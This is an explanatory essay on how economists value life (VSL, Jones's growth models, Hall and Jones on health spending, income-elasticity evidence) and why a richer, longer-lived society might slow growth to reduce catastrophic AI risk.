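# The rising value of life as a reason for slower, safer growth after AI extends lifespans

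## What does it mean to say that life becomes more valuable?

Economists measure the value of life by what people give up to lower their own chance of dying. By this measure, life becomes more valuable as a society grows richer, and its value may rise faster than income. Charles Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, built growth models on that possibility and concluded that a rich society may do best to grow more slowly than it could, for the sake of safety. The idea now applies to artificial intelligence, because the technology that speeds up growth might also slow or reverse ageing, and it might kill everyone.

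Suppose the medical part of that promise comes true, and people expect to live for several centuries. A developer then proposes to launch a more powerful AI, which would make everyone much richer if it worked but would end the human race if it went badly wrong. This society has two reasons to be more cautious than people are today: its members have more years to lose, and those years are probably more comfortable. The two reasons differ in strength, so it helps to start with how people put a number on the value of a life.

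### From lives to small risks

In an example from Murphy and Topel's *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), workers demand an extra $500 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident. Among 10,000 such workers, the job causes one more death a year on average, and together they receive an extra $5 million for taking the risk. That sum is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay to remove small death risks that add up to one expected death. Researchers estimate it from wages in dangerous jobs and from the prices of products that prevent fatal injuries. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated in March 2026, puts the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

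The $5 million in the example is not a sum that any worker accepted in exchange for certain death. Someone facing certain death would usually give everything they owned to avoid it, and most people would refuse any sum to accept it, so neither case gives a usable price. The VSL also doesn't measure the earnings lost when someone dies. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, showed that in theory it can be higher or lower than those earnings, depending on how much people enjoy being alive relative to what they consume.

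In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling shifted the question from valuing lives to valuing reductions in the risk of death, but the problem of how to weigh lives was older. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces it to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. RAND's study of a first strike on the Soviet Union, completed in 1950, gave no weight to the lives of aircrews and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. The Air Force's leaders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to look for a way to weigh lives. Banzhaf illustrates Schelling's approach with a city of one million where cleaner air lowers each resident's risk of death by one in 500,000. That saves two lives on average, and nobody knows whose. At a VSL of $10 million, each resident would pay $20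 for the cleaner air. The word "life" in the name still misleads people, and Banzhaf reports that the economist Trudy Cameron wants to drop the term and speak of swapping money for "microrisks".

Later economists extended the price of a single risk into a theory of what the rest of a person's life is worth. In 1973, Dan Usher made an early attempt to count longer lives in national income. Rosen derived formulas for the value of a risk at any given age, and Murphy and Topel used similar ones to estimate the monetary value of the fall in American death rates over the twentieth century. Jones's models use the same theory.

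A VSL is a price for small risks of death, and catastrophic AI risk (δ, the probability that AI kills everyone) may not be small. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) multiplies a 1% risk of death by $10 million and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per person, about $85,000. The amount can exceed a year's output because the VSL prices all of a person's remaining life. But at a 20% risk the result is $2 million, which most people could not pay. To judge whether a risk of that size is worth taking, the models compare wellbeing directly and use the VSL only to work out how much wellbeing a year of life contains.

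### Wellbeing, death and the ceiling

Flow utility, u(c), is the wellbeing a person gets from living a year in which they consume c. Wellbeing has no natural zero, so the models assign zero to being dead. Rosen explains that this doesn't affect choices between gambles with one's life, because they depend only on the gap between living and being dead, and subtracting the same number from both leaves that gap unchanged.

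Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula for flow utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature, γ, describes how fast the wellbeing gained from extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the doubling before it.

The constant ū is needed because, when γ = 2, the other term in the formula is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Without a positive constant, the formula would rank even the most comfortable life below death. With one, life ranks above death if consumption is high enough. The constant is also a ceiling on flow utility. As consumption grows without limit, −1/c approaches zero and flow utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. Every value of γ above 1 produces such a ceiling. Log utility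 has no ceiling, though it rises slowly.

The formula is safer to use for rich countries getting richer than for the very poor. Jones's calibration for γ = 2 sets ū = 7 and measures consumption in units of the US average, about $40,000. Flow utility then reaches zero at a seventh of that, roughly $5,700 a year. Read literally, this implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead. Jones (2013), an earlier version of *Life and Growth*, calls the threshold very low for plausible parameters and ignores it, but $5,700 is not very low. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, puts the same threshold at $1,000, around the global poverty line.

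Two more quantities determine how much future years count. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which future wellbeing counts for less, apart from the chance of dying. The death rate, m, is the yearly probability of dying from ordinary causes. If m is constant, life expectancy is 1/m, so a death rate of 1% means 100 years and a death rate of 0.5% means 200. Real death rates climb steeply with age. A constant m describes somebody who never ages, which fits a future of extended lifespans better than it fits people today. A year of life t years from now has the weight e^(−(ρ+m)t). With ρ and m both at 1%, a year of life 50 years from now counts for about 37% as much as a year now. If m falls to 0.5%, that rises to about 47%.

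### A year of life in years of consumption

Flow utility comes in units that nobody can observe. To turn it into money, divide u(c) by u′(c), the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. That gives the value of the year in dollars. Dividing again by c expresses it in years of current consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c).

Jones calibrates the value of a year of life from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is about $10 million for a 40-year-old American. Such a person has perhaps 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000. That is a little over six times annual consumption of $40,000, so Jones sets v = 6.

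Six is a reasonable round number for the ratio, but it could be much lower or higher. Both inputs have grown since it was calculated. Jones gives consumption per person of $56,000 for 2023, and the US Department of Transportation lists a VSL of $13.2 million for the same year. Dividing that VSL over 40 years gives a ratio of 5.9. Murphy and Topel discount future years and count the value of leisure, and they get a similar result. Their preferred figure for a 50-year-old man earning $60,000 is $373,000, about six times his income, but the other parameter values they try give figures from $169,000 to $731,000. Rosen, who worked with the reciprocal of v(c), had found a much lower ratio for men in risky jobs, about 2.8 at an interest rate of 8% and 1.2 at 2%, though he added that some other estimates of the VSL were as much as five times his own. Dividing by 40 also treats a year in one's seventies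 as worth as much now as the coming year. Discounting those later years at 2% would raise Jones's ratio from six to about nine.

How v(c) changes with consumption matters more for the argument. If today's consumption is set to 1, v(c) = 7c − 1 for γ = 2 and v(c) = 6 + log c for log utility. The figures below are illustrations calculated from these two formulas.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Flow utility, γ = 2 | Value of a year of life, γ = 2 | Value of a year of life, log utility |
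|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 13 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 69 | 8.3 |

With γ = 2, doubling consumption takes the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption, and a tenfold rise takes it to 69. In dollars the change is more drastic still, since each year of consumption has grown too: $240,000 becomes about $1 million, and then $27.6 million. Log utility barely stirs. To bring v(c) from 6 to 10, as Jones calculates, consumption would have to grow 55-fold under log utility but only by 57% under γ = 2. (For γ below 1, with ū set to zero, v(c) stays at 1/(1−γ) however rich people become, so life never gains on consumption at all.)

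The second column of the table shows that a person ten times richer than today's average gets only 15% more wellbeing from a year of life. Nearly all of the rise from 6 to 69 comes from the denominator, because an extra 1% of consumption adds only a tenth as much wellbeing for the richer person as it does for today's average person. So when economists find that life has become more valuable, they are mostly finding that extra consumption adds less wellbeing. They are not finding that rich lives are much better than poor ones, or that they matter more. A poor person's VSL is low largely because that person cannot spare the money.

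v(c) determines how large a lasting gain in consumption is needed to offset a given risk of death. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the gain is about 0.6% when v = 6 and about 7% when v = 69.

All this assumes that people move along one fixed curve as they grow richer, which Trammell doubts. He suggests that a typical person would be worse off with unlimited quantities of the goods on sale in London in 1500 than with enough of the goods on sale in 2025, so new products shift the curve. The VSL could even fall if future products made the next dollar more useful by a larger proportion than they made life better.

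### Richer years and more of them

Leaving discounting aside, the VSL is roughly the value of one year of life multiplied by the number of years left. It rises with income, because v(c) and its dollar equivalent grow as people consume more, and with longevity, because a death takes away more years. On Jones's figures with γ = 2, doubling consumption would raise the VSL from about $10 million to about $42 million, while doubling the years left instead would raise it to about $19 million.

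Murphy and Topel derive an income elasticity above 1.33 for the value of a year of life, so a 1% rise in income raises that value, in dollars, by more than 1.33%. The result depends on assumptions about how willing people are to shift consumption between years. Direct estimates of how the value of a statistical life (VSL) changes with income are a different and more contested kind of evidence.

The effect of longevity on the value of life is easiest to see within a single life. Murphy and Topel calculate that the value of remaining life falls from about $7 million near age 30 to $5 million at 50 because fewer years are left, even though the value of a single year is still rising between those ages. Banzhaf recounts that when the US Environmental Protection Agency applied this logic in 2003 and set a lower VSL for elderly people than for the young, a public outcry over the "senior death discount"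 forced it to back down.

The same logic applies in reverse when medicine improves. People no longer threatened by heart disease have more reason to pay for progress against cancer, because they are more likely to live long enough to get it. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in death rates after 1970 raised the value of further health progress by about 18%. Trammell compares 25-year-old American men in 1940, who had 42.5 years ahead of them on average, with those in 1980, who had 47.4. Without discounting, the added years alone would raise their VSL by about 11.5%.

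So far, longer lives have contributed only modestly to the rise in the value of life. Life extension could contribute far more, since moving from 40 remaining years to 400 would multiply the VSL by ten, before discounting gives less weight to distant years. The long-lived society of the opening example would not necessarily be ten times as wary of the next AI, because its members would lose more in a catastrophe but would also enjoy any lasting gain in consumption for longer. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the length of the future multiplies the loss and the gain equally, so it does not affect the decision, which depends on v(c), the size of the risk and how much growth the AI brings. There is no such offset when v(c) rises with income, and Jones's argument for giving up growth starts from that rise.

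## Why would a richer society give up growth for safety?

A richer society might give up growth because, beyond a certain level of comfort, people gain more from extra years of life than from extra consumption. Economists first applied this idea to medical care. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) tries to explain why the share of resources Americans devoted to health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. Life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years over the same period.

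Hall and Jones proposed that people were buying more health because they were richer. A third car adds little to the life of someone who already owns two, but an extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything they have. Hall and Jones thought the common explanation, that expensive new treatments had driven spending up, was incomplete. Nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists, and somebody had to decide that it was worth inventing. Health's share of GDP had also risen in nearly every advanced country, though these countries paid for care in very different ways.

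### More years or more consumption

In the simplest version of their model, everyone faces the same death rate at every age and nobody discounts the future, so lifetime wellbeing is life expectancy multiplied by u(c). People divide a fixed income between consumption and health spending, which lengthens their lives.

The best division depends on v(c), the value of a year of life. A 1% longer life raises lifetime wellbeing by 1%. A 1% rise in consumption raises it by only 1/v(c) percent, which is about 0.17% when v = 6. Let η be the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. People have divided their income well when the last dollar does as much good on either side, and this happens when

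health spending / consumption = η · v(c).

Suppose, as an illustration, that η is 0.05. With γ = 2 and today's v of 6, people should spend 23% of their income on health. If their consumption doubles, v rises to 13 and the best share rises to 39%. If it grows tenfold, the best share rises to 78%. Under log utility, v rises much more slowly, and the same tenfold increase raises the best share only to 29%.

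After *Life and Growth* came out, Marginal Revolution's *Will all of economic growth be absorbed into life extension?* (2016) offered readers a choice between two societies. In one, people live very long lives and their standard of living never changes. In the other, they die at 80 but double their standard of living every generation. The choice turns on whether flow utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6 and no year can be worth more than 7. Eighty years of unlimited wealth are then worth at most 560, and someone living on today's consumption passes that total at the age of 93. Log utility has no ceiling, so the society that keeps getting richer eventually comes out ahead. Against people who live to 400, though, it would need about 35 doublings. (Both calculations leave out discounting.)

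As a society gets richer, the share of its income spent on health stops rising if further spending no longer extends life. In Hall and Jones's model, the share rises when the value of extra consumption falls faster than the effectiveness of extra care. If nobody could live past 100 whatever doctors did, the share would level off. They estimated how well care worked at each age, assuming that medical technology and spending accounted for two-thirds of the long decline in death rates. For the very young and the middle-aged, a 1% increase in health inputs cut deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide by roughly 0.25% to 0.4%, compared with about 0.04% for the oldest groups. A treatment that slowed ageing would presumably make care more effective for the oldest groups, and so raise the share of income worth spending on health.

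The argument can hold even if each added year is worth less than the one before. Hall and Jones show that the health share still rises when lifetime wellbeing grows much more slowly than the length of life, provided that each 1% of extra life always adds the same percentage to wellbeing. This matters because people might well value a life of several centuries at less than several times an ordinary life.

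Hall and Jones estimated that saving the life of a 40-year-old through extra health spending cost $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, both in 2000 dollars. Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) at the time ran from about $2 million to $9 million, so health spending on this age group was either about right or too low.

They then calculated how much a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximise total expected wellbeing, would spend on health. In most of their projections, the best share of GDP to spend on health passes 30% by the middle of this century. In a later summary of the work, Jones put the baseline figure at 33% in 2050, rising further if growth continued. These figures estimate what would be worth spending and ignore how governments and insurers actually decide. They also show how much a rich society might pay for a modest gain, because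 life expectancy in the simulations reaches only about 81 by 2050.

### Russian roulette

Hall and Jones took growth as given, but in *Life and Growth* Jones treated it as a risky choice that society makes. He began with a model he called Russian roulette, in which most new ideas raise consumption but an occasional one causes a disaster.

Each generation in this model is a single person who lives for one period and makes one decision. She inherits enough knowledge to consume c. If she does no research, she consumes c in safety. If she does research, then with probability 1 − δ it succeeds and her consumption rises by a proportion ḡ, and with probability δ it kills her. The disaster could come from any technology, but the same δ can stand for catastrophic AI risk. Because being dead counts as zero, her two options are worth

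- research: (1 − δ) · u(c(1 + ḡ))
- stopping: u(c)

If the growth on offer is small, success adds about u′(c)ḡc to her wellbeing. Research then pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − δ) · u′(c)ḡc > δ · u(c).

Dividing both sides by (1 − δ)u′(c)c gives Jones's rule. Research continues only while

ḡ > [δ / (1 − δ)] · v(c).

The growth on offer and the risk are the same for every generation, so only v(c), the value of life relative to consumption, can change the decision.

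If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, v(c) never changes, so if one generation finds the gamble worthwhile, later generations will too, and research goes on forever. If γ is above 1, v(c) rises without limit as people grow richer, so at some level of consumption the required growth exceeds what research can deliver, and research stops for good. Under log utility, v(c) also rises without limit, though slowly, so research eventually stops in that case too.

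The table below shows the highest risk that a generation should accept for a 50% rise in consumption. The figures are illustrative and come from an exact comparison of the two options. In all three columns a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, which requires ū = 7 for γ = 2, ū = 6 for log utility, and γ = 5/6 for the case where γ is below 1.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 5/6 | Log utility | γ = 2 |
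|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 4.7% | 0.5% |

At today's consumption, the three societies would make nearly the same choice. Once they are ten times richer, the society with γ = 2 accepts less than a tenth of the risk it accepts now. Nearly all of that drop occurs because growth adds less utility when people are richer. A 50% rise in consumption adds 0.33 to flow utility today but only 0.033 at ten times today's consumption.

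(Jones's approximate rule would give 7.7%, 3.7% and 0.7% for γ = 2. It is too generous when growth is fast, because it values the whole 50% gain as highly as its first dollar.)

As people get richer, they may turn down even fast growth if it is risky. With γ = 2 and today's consumption, a 1% risk is worth taking for a gain in consumption of about 6.5%. At ten times today's consumption, the gain would have to be 230%. Above about 14 times today's consumption, no gain would justify the risk, because people would already be within 1% of the ceiling on flow utility.

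All of the societies in the table would at first accept a 1% risk per generation for 50% growth, but they would stop at very different times. With γ = 2, research would end after four successful generations, when consumption had grown about fivefold. Under log utility, it would continue for about 85 generations, until people consumed hundreds of trillions of times as much as today. If a disaster would end the human race, the society with γ = 2 has a 96% chance of surviving until it stops, and the log-utility society has only about a 43% chance. The society with γ = 5/6 never stops, so the disaster eventually comes.

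The choice between full-speed research and none at all is crude. In a 2011 version of the model, Jones let each generation pick any growth rate, with faster growth bringing a higher death rate. For γ of 1 or more, each generation picks a slower rate than the one before, and consumption settles at a constant level. He explains the result with sushi. Someone who already eats it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack gains less from having it at breakfast too than from an extra day of life on which to eat it.

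That constant level of consumption depends on how risk responds to growth. If risk rises more than proportionally with the growth rate, very slow growth adds almost no risk, so some growth is always worth having. Growth then slows towards zero, but consumption keeps rising without limit. For this reason, Jones called the constant level "somewhat fragile" and put more trust in the prediction that growth would slow.

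He also pointed out that the death rate in the model can describe two different dangers. One is a separate risk to each person, like the side effects of a new drug, where faster growth shortens the average life but society carries on. The other is a single risk that everyone dies at once. The people in the model make the same choice in either case, because each cares only about their own survival and consumption.

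### Two kinds of ideas

In the Russian roulette model, research can only make the world more dangerous. Real research has also produced vaccines, seatbelts and antilock brakes, and Jones's main model includes such inventions. Its scientists can look for ideas that raise consumption or save lives, and its workers can make consumption goods or life-saving goods. The life-saving goods include medicines, pollution scrubbers, child safety locks and pool lifeguards. Jones made the two sectors as alike as he could, so that any difference in their growth comes from people's preferences and from how well life-saving goods work.

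If h is the quantity of life-saving goods per person, the death rate is

m = h^(−β).

The parameter β describes how well these goods work. When h rises by 1%, the death rate falls by about β percent. With β = 0.25, doubling h cuts the death rate by 16%.

Suppose first that society keeps the same proportion of its scientists and workers in each sector forever. Both sectors then settle down to the same growth rate,

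ḡ = [αλ / (1 − φ)] · n̄,

where n̄ is the rate of population growth. Growth depends on population because ideas come from people, and a larger population has more scientists. The fraction in front combines how much new ideas add to output (α), how much of an increase in research effort turns into new ideas (λ) and how far past discoveries help with new ones (φ). If it equals 1, a population that grows by 1% a year can sustain 1% growth in consumption per person. This ḡ is the feasible growth rate, against which Jones measures what a society gives up.

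Life expectancy in this economy keeps rising even if nobody shifts resources towards safety. The death rate falls at β times the feasible growth rate. With β = 0.25 and feasible growth of 2% a year, the death rate would halve about every 140 years.

A planner would not keep the proportions fixed. Jones shows that the best division of workers at any moment satisfies

(workers in life-saving) / (workers in consumption) = β · m · V,

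where V is the value of a statistical life divided by yearly consumption. The product m · V is the value of the deaths that people can still expect each year, and β is the share of that loss that a given percentage increase in life-saving goods would prevent. The division of scientists depends on the same product.

As the economy grows, better life-saving goods lower the death rate, m, while richer people put a higher value, V, on preventing each death. The rise in V can outweigh the fall in m. For example, if ρ and m are both 1% and v is 6, V is about 300 years of consumption. With β = 0.25, the planner puts 43% of workers into life-saving. If consumption and life-saving goods both double, with γ = 2, the death rate falls to 0.84%, but v rises to 13 and V to about 700, so the best share of workers in life-saving rises to 60%.

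Longer life has the opposite effect when people are no richer. If the death rate halves to 0.5% and consumption stays the same, each death takes away more years of life, so V rises from 300 to 400, but there are only half as many deaths to prevent. The share of resources the planner spends on saving lives falls from 43% to 33%. Without discounting, the extra years would exactly offset the fall in deaths, and the share would not change. So in this model, greater wealth raises the share of resources spent on safety, but longer life alone does not.

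That result concerns deaths that medicine and safety equipment can prevent. Curing heart disease leaves fewer people to save from it, but does not lower the chance that an AI kills everyone. A society that had nearly abolished ordinary death would still face all of that risk.

### Which side wins

In the long run, the planner's choice depends on whether the death rate falls faster than V rises. The death rate falls at β times the growth rate of life-saving goods. For γ above 1, V rises at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption. Jones finds that the choice therefore depends on whether γ is larger or smaller than 1 + β.

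If γ is larger than 1 + β, the value of each life rises faster than the number of preventable deaths falls. The planner keeps moving scientists and workers into life-saving, and the proportion left in the consumption sector shrinks towards zero. Consumption still grows, but more slowly than it could.

If γ is smaller than 1 + β, the planner runs out of deaths to prevent faster than the value of preventing each one rises. People and research then gradually move to the consumption sector, which grows at the full feasible rate, while life-saving goods grow more slowly. The two sectors grow at the same rate only if γ equals 1 + β.

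So life can become more valuable relative to consumption without giving society any reason to slow consumption growth. With β = 0.25 and γ = 1.1, V rises forever, yet the planner eventually assigns nearly everyone to work on consumption. The same happens under log utility, which does not slow long-run consumption growth in the two-sector model even though it stops growth in the Russian roulette model.

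When γ is above 1 + β, safety is a luxury good in a strong sense, because the share of resources worth spending on survival rises toward 100% as income grows. Jones uses "luxury good" more loosely, for any preferences under which growth makes people disproportionately concerned with safety.

### How much consumption growth to give up

Jones calls the resulting slowdown the growth drag, and measures it by optimal consumption growth as a fraction of feasible growth. A lower number means that society gives up more. For γ above 1 + β, the formula is

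growth drag = [1 + β(1 + k)] / [1 + (γ − 1)(1 + k)], where k = αλ / (1 − φ).

If β = 0.25, γ = 2 and k = 1, the numerator is 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 and the denominator is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, so the growth drag is 1.5 / 3 = 0.50. If consumption could grow by 2% a year, it should grow by 1%, which means it would double over 70 years instead of quadrupling.

Half of that loss comes from workers leaving the consumption sector and half from scientists leaving it. The sector's share of all scientists shrinks towards zero, but the number working in it still grows, because population growth increases the total number of scientists faster than the share shrinks. Scientists therefore keep producing new consumption ideas, though more slowly than they could.

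Jones worked out the growth drag for a range of plausible values:

| k = αλ / (1 − φ) | β = 0.25, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.25, γ = 2 | β = 0.10, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.10, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The average is 0.56, so consumption grows at a little over half its feasible rate. These numbers come from Jones's April 2013 draft, the last revision listed in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* before the article appeared in 2016. In the published abstract, Jones draws the same general conclusion, that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the feasible rate and in some cases zero.

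In the table, society gives up more consumption growth when β is 0.10 than when it is 0.25, even though a lower β means that life-saving goods are less effective. With a low β, the death rate falls slowly, so many deaths are still left to prevent when people have become rich enough to care a great deal about preventing them. Highly effective life-saving goods would lower the death rate sooner and free more people to produce consumption goods.

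Moving people into life-saving work gives society a lower death rate at every date than keeping its proportions fixed would, but the death rate doesn't fall any faster in the long run. In both cases it eventually falls at β times the feasible growth rate. The planner accepts permanently slower consumption growth in exchange for the lower death rate because extra consumption has come to add so little to well-being.

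"Giving up growth" is also misleading because, in this model, only the growth of consumption goods slows. GDP counts life-saving goods too, and in the long run GDP per person grows at the full feasible rate whatever the value of γ. This happens because the life-saving sector takes over more of the economy, so its growth rate becomes the growth rate of GDP.

Jones simulated the path from today's economy to that long run. He chose parameters so that, in the model's present day, a year of life was worth 3.5 years of consumption, GDP per person grew about 2% a year, and roughly a quarter of scientists worked on saving lives. This required γ of about 2.7 and β of about 0.6, both well above the values in the table.

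| Yearly growth per person | Today | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Life-saving goods | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| GDP | 1.9% | 3.2% |

GDP growth speeds up while consumption growth slows. At the long-run rates, consumption would grow about 3.6-fold in a century, when it could have grown 23-fold. In the year that represents the present, the planner already devotes 36% of GDP to life-saving. Output of life-saving goods is growing faster than output of consumption goods that year because more people are making them, even though technology is improving faster for consumption goods.

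Jones says the simulation shows what the model can produce and isn't a forecast for the United States. He assumed an economy run as well as possible, and he doubted that the American health system is run that well. He also had little good information about how research in the two sectors works, and other parameter values can produce paths with a different shape.

Jones was also cautious about whether growth should stop or only slow down. The two models give different answers because they assume different sources of danger. In the Russian roulette model, research itself can kill people, however advanced society already is, so the only way to be safe is to stop. In the two-sector model, consumption ideas never kill anyone, and the death rate depends on how many life-saving goods people have. Growth in consumption does harm there only by taking up scientists and workers who could have been saving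 lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes the same point, that growth in this model is merely less good than safety and competes with it for resources. Jones wrote that economists have relatively little information for choosing between the two models.

Which model fits AI better depends on where the risk comes from. If every launch of a more powerful system carries a danger that preparation can't remove, the decision looks like Russian roulette, and a rich enough society should stop. If more safety research can make the systems safe, the two-sector model fits better, and the rising value of life is a reason to move people into that work. *Existential Risk and Growth* combines the two models by including both a danger that grows with the economy and a safety sector.

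## Does the value of life in fact rise faster than income?

Economists who followed workers in one country over several decades found that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rose faster than income. Most who compared richer people with poorer ones found that it rises more slowly, at least in rich countries. Jones's case for giving up growth holds only if the VSL rises faster than income, and it also depends on how much faster.

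### How fast the VSL has to rise

The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, people who become ten times richer have a VSL ten times as high, so a year of life is still worth the same number of years of consumption. That number, v(c), rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

The illustrative figures in the table below show what a tenfold rise in income would do at four elasticities. They start from Jones's VSL of $10 million and v of 6, and assume that life expectancy doesn't change.

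| Income elasticity of the VSL | VSL after tenfold growth | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $32 million | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | $100 million | 6 |
| 1.5 | $316 million | 19 |
| 2.0 | $1 billion | 60 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, people would pay more dollars to avoid a given risk as they grew richer, but a smaller share of their income. A small percentage gain in consumption would justify about three times the risk it justifies today.

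In Jones's formula for flow utility, the elasticity depends on the curvature, γ. If life expectancy stays the same,

income elasticity of the VSL = γ + 1/v(c).

With v at 6, this comes to 2.17 for γ = 2, 1.17 for log utility and exactly 1 for γ = 5/6. In the Russian roulette model, any elasticity that stays above 1 for good will eventually bring research to a stop. In the two-sector model, consumption growth slows only if γ is larger than 1 + β, where β describes how well life-saving goods work. If β is 0.25, the elasticity has to be above about 1.4 today. (The threshold drifts down towards 1.25 as people get richer and 1/v shrinks.)

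### Following one country's workers

Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, studied American men aged 18 to 45 in the five censuses from 1940 to 1980. They matched each man's industry to its rate of fatal accidents and estimated how much extra employers paid for dangerous work, allowing for education, race, marital status and place of residence. Jobs became much safer, yet the extra pay for a given risk went up, and the VSL rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. Costa and Kahn concluded that the demand for safety had grown, since the extra pay should have fallen if men had cared less about further safety once their jobs were fairly safe.

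Their elasticity is 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the form of the wage equation, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.9 to 2.1 and 1.3 to 2.1. They estimated it from only five VSLs, one per census, and national income per person. When they used the men's own hourly wages instead of national income, the central estimates hardly changed, but the intervals widened to about 0 to 3. They also had no comparable figures for non-fatal injuries, which tend to happen in the same jobs. When they included injuries for 1980 alone, the estimated extra pay for fatal risk fell by about a quarter. On balance, though, they thought the biases in their data made the rise look too small, partly because the wage figures leave out benefits, which had become a larger part of pay by 1980.

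Some of the rise came from men in 1980 having more years left to live, not from higher income. But removing Trammell's estimate of that effect would lower Costa and Kahn's elasticity by only about 0.1.

With v at 6, an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 implies a γ of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. That is just enough to slow consumption growth in the two-sector model, though Jones cited the study as support for a γ of about 2. He also cited *Survival is a Luxury Good*, a 2000 paper on workers in Taiwan. A later revision turned the title into a question.

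Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, used yearly surveys of more than 10,000 Taiwanese workers from 1982 to 1997. The VSL rose fivefold, while household earnings rose by 60% and GDP per person grew about two and a half times. Comparing the VSL with household earnings gives an elasticity between two and five. Hammitt and colleagues now think this comparison is misleading. Workers reveal their VSL by choosing among the jobs on offer, and in Taiwan those jobs changed as wages rose, accidents fell and the extra pay for danger increased. Changes in the average VSL from year to year therefore combine changes in what workers wanted with changes in what employers offered.

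To separate the two, they predicted the level of risk each worker would choose, given their age, education, household and so on, and calculated the worker's VSL at that level. They then pooled all 16 years and measured how the VSL varied with household income, which gave an elasticity of 0.65 to 0.91.

The lower estimate has weaknesses too. The wage equation assumes that, within a given year, an extra unit of risk raises everybody's pay by the same percentage. A worker who earns twice as much per hour then has twice the VSL almost automatically, so part of the result comes from this assumption rather than from workers' behaviour. An elasticity of 0.91 also leaves most of the rise in Taiwan's VSL unexplained, since a 60% rise in household earnings would raise the VSL by about 53%, and the estimated rise was about 400%. Hammitt and colleagues suggest other causes. Young industries such as electronics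 offered better careers, so steelmakers and other employers with dangerous jobs may have had to pay more to keep their staff, regardless of how much the staff valued safety. The workforce also grew older and more experienced.

Besides Costa and Kahn's work, Hammitt and colleagues knew of only one other study that had estimated a population's VSL at different dates. Its surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3.0. Taiwan and Chengdu were growing quickly from a low base, so neither is a close guide to what happens when a rich society gets richer.

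### Comparing richer and poorer people

Far more studies compare people at different incomes than track one population over time. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and estimated an income elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, put it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 elsewhere. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys that ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. The average elasticity was close to 1, but only about 0.55 for richer countries.

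In most of this work, the elasticity falls as people get richer. Hammitt and colleagues mention an American wage study with an unusually high average of about 1.4, but even there the elasticity fell from 2.2 among the lowest-paid tenth of workers to 1.2 among the highest-paid tenth. In Jones's formula, the elasticity also declines somewhat, because 1/v shrinks as income grows, but it can never fall below γ. If rich countries have an elasticity of 0.55, γ must be lower than that, and a year of life loses value relative to consumption as people get richer. This is a problem for the argument for slower, safer growth, which concerns societies richer than any that exist today.

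### Why the estimates differ

Standard theory gives no reason for the elasticity to depend on whether researchers compare people or dates, so the difference must come from what else varies in each comparison. A person's income in one year is a noisy measure of their expected lifetime earnings, and such noise usually pulls the estimated elasticity towards zero. In comparisons between countries, national averages may be a poor guide to individuals, and countries differ in their safety laws and insurance as well as in income.

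In a comparison over time, the measured effect of income includes the effects of everything that changed along with it, such as longer lives, better knowledge of risks, different industries and new products. Trammell argues that new products can shift the whole relationship between consumption and wellbeing. People alive at the same time can mostly buy the same products, so a comparison between them comes closer to measuring γ. The change over time is more useful for predicting how much a richer society will value life, provided that the other influences continue as before.

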